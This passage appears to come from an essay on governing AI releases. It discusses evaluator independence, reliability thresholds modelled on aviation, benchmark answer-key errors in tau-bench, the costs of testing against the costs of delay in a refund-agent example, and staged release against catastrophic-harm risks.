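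In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's detailed standard for independence still has large gaps. He objects that its check on employment misses pending job offers, and that the forum's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also points out that evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be lenient, even if their payment doesn't depend on the findings. OpenAI's pilot includes disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods, which may help with the problem of job offers. But as long as each company chooses its own evaluators, it can decline to invite a harsh one again.

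A public body could choose the evaluators instead, or set standards that all of them must meet. OpenAI supports two California bills in this area, SB 813 on infrastructure for independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. This could happen if a certificate from an easy assessment helped a company defend itself after its product hurt somebody.

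### The dispute over fixed thresholds

Whoever judges the case for release needs to know whether a particular result should stop it. Researchers at Princeton University recommend that reliability thresholds inform such decisions, as they do in aviation. Nobody can quietly lower a published threshold after seeing the score, and outsiders could see how close a model such as Astra 6.1 had come to passing. The researchers also want AI developers to have an anonymous incident reporting system like aviation's, so that failures in use can improve later tests.

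A release threshold depends on a test that may be faulty. The Princeton University group found that wrong answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. An agent that solves a task and is rightly confident looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, nearly every agent's predictability score improved. A regulator who had set a minimum for that score could have rejected agents because of errors in the benchmark.

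Evidence can also cost more than the harm it would prevent. If each trial costs 50 cents to run and grade, the shop with expensive goods would pay $37,500 for its 75,000 trials, which is almost four years of losses at the $800 a month it was willing to bear. Capping refunds or hiring a part-time employee to check the largest ones would be a better use of the money.

Waiting has risks too, because the shop still has to handle refunds in the meantime. Suppose its employees make one harmful decision in 400 requests, and the agent has made none in 1,500 trials, which supports an upper limit of one in 500 on its true rate. The agent hasn't yet met a threshold of one in 1,000. But if its true rate is no worse than one in 500, the employees will make at least five more harmful decisions than the agent would in each month of further testing. A threshold based on the employees' record would have let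 the shop start using the agent sooner.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about cybersecurity. The company says AI can give cyber defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage, and urges governments to get advanced models to defenders during that period. A delay could leave flaws in hospital or bank software unrepaired. But OpenAI profits from releasing its models, and the same abilities help attackers. The argument is strongest for early access limited to vetted defenders.

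Competition makes a threshold harder for one company to keep alone. In December 2026, OpenAI called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. Its reasoning, summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), is that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. The proposal leaves open the level of the first threshold and how a developer would pass it.

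Releasing in stages lets the refund shop be cautious while avoiding much of the delay. Thirty clean trials are enough for the first 1% of customers, who begin to benefit while the shop collects evidence for the rest, and the shop can repay anyone the agent harms. This reasoning fails for a model that could help somebody attack a power grid, because one dangerous user among the first 1% could do as much damage as after a full release, and the developer couldn't undo it. For harm of that kind, there is a much stronger case for making the developer meet a threshold before anyone outside gets access, even if other users lose something from the delay.
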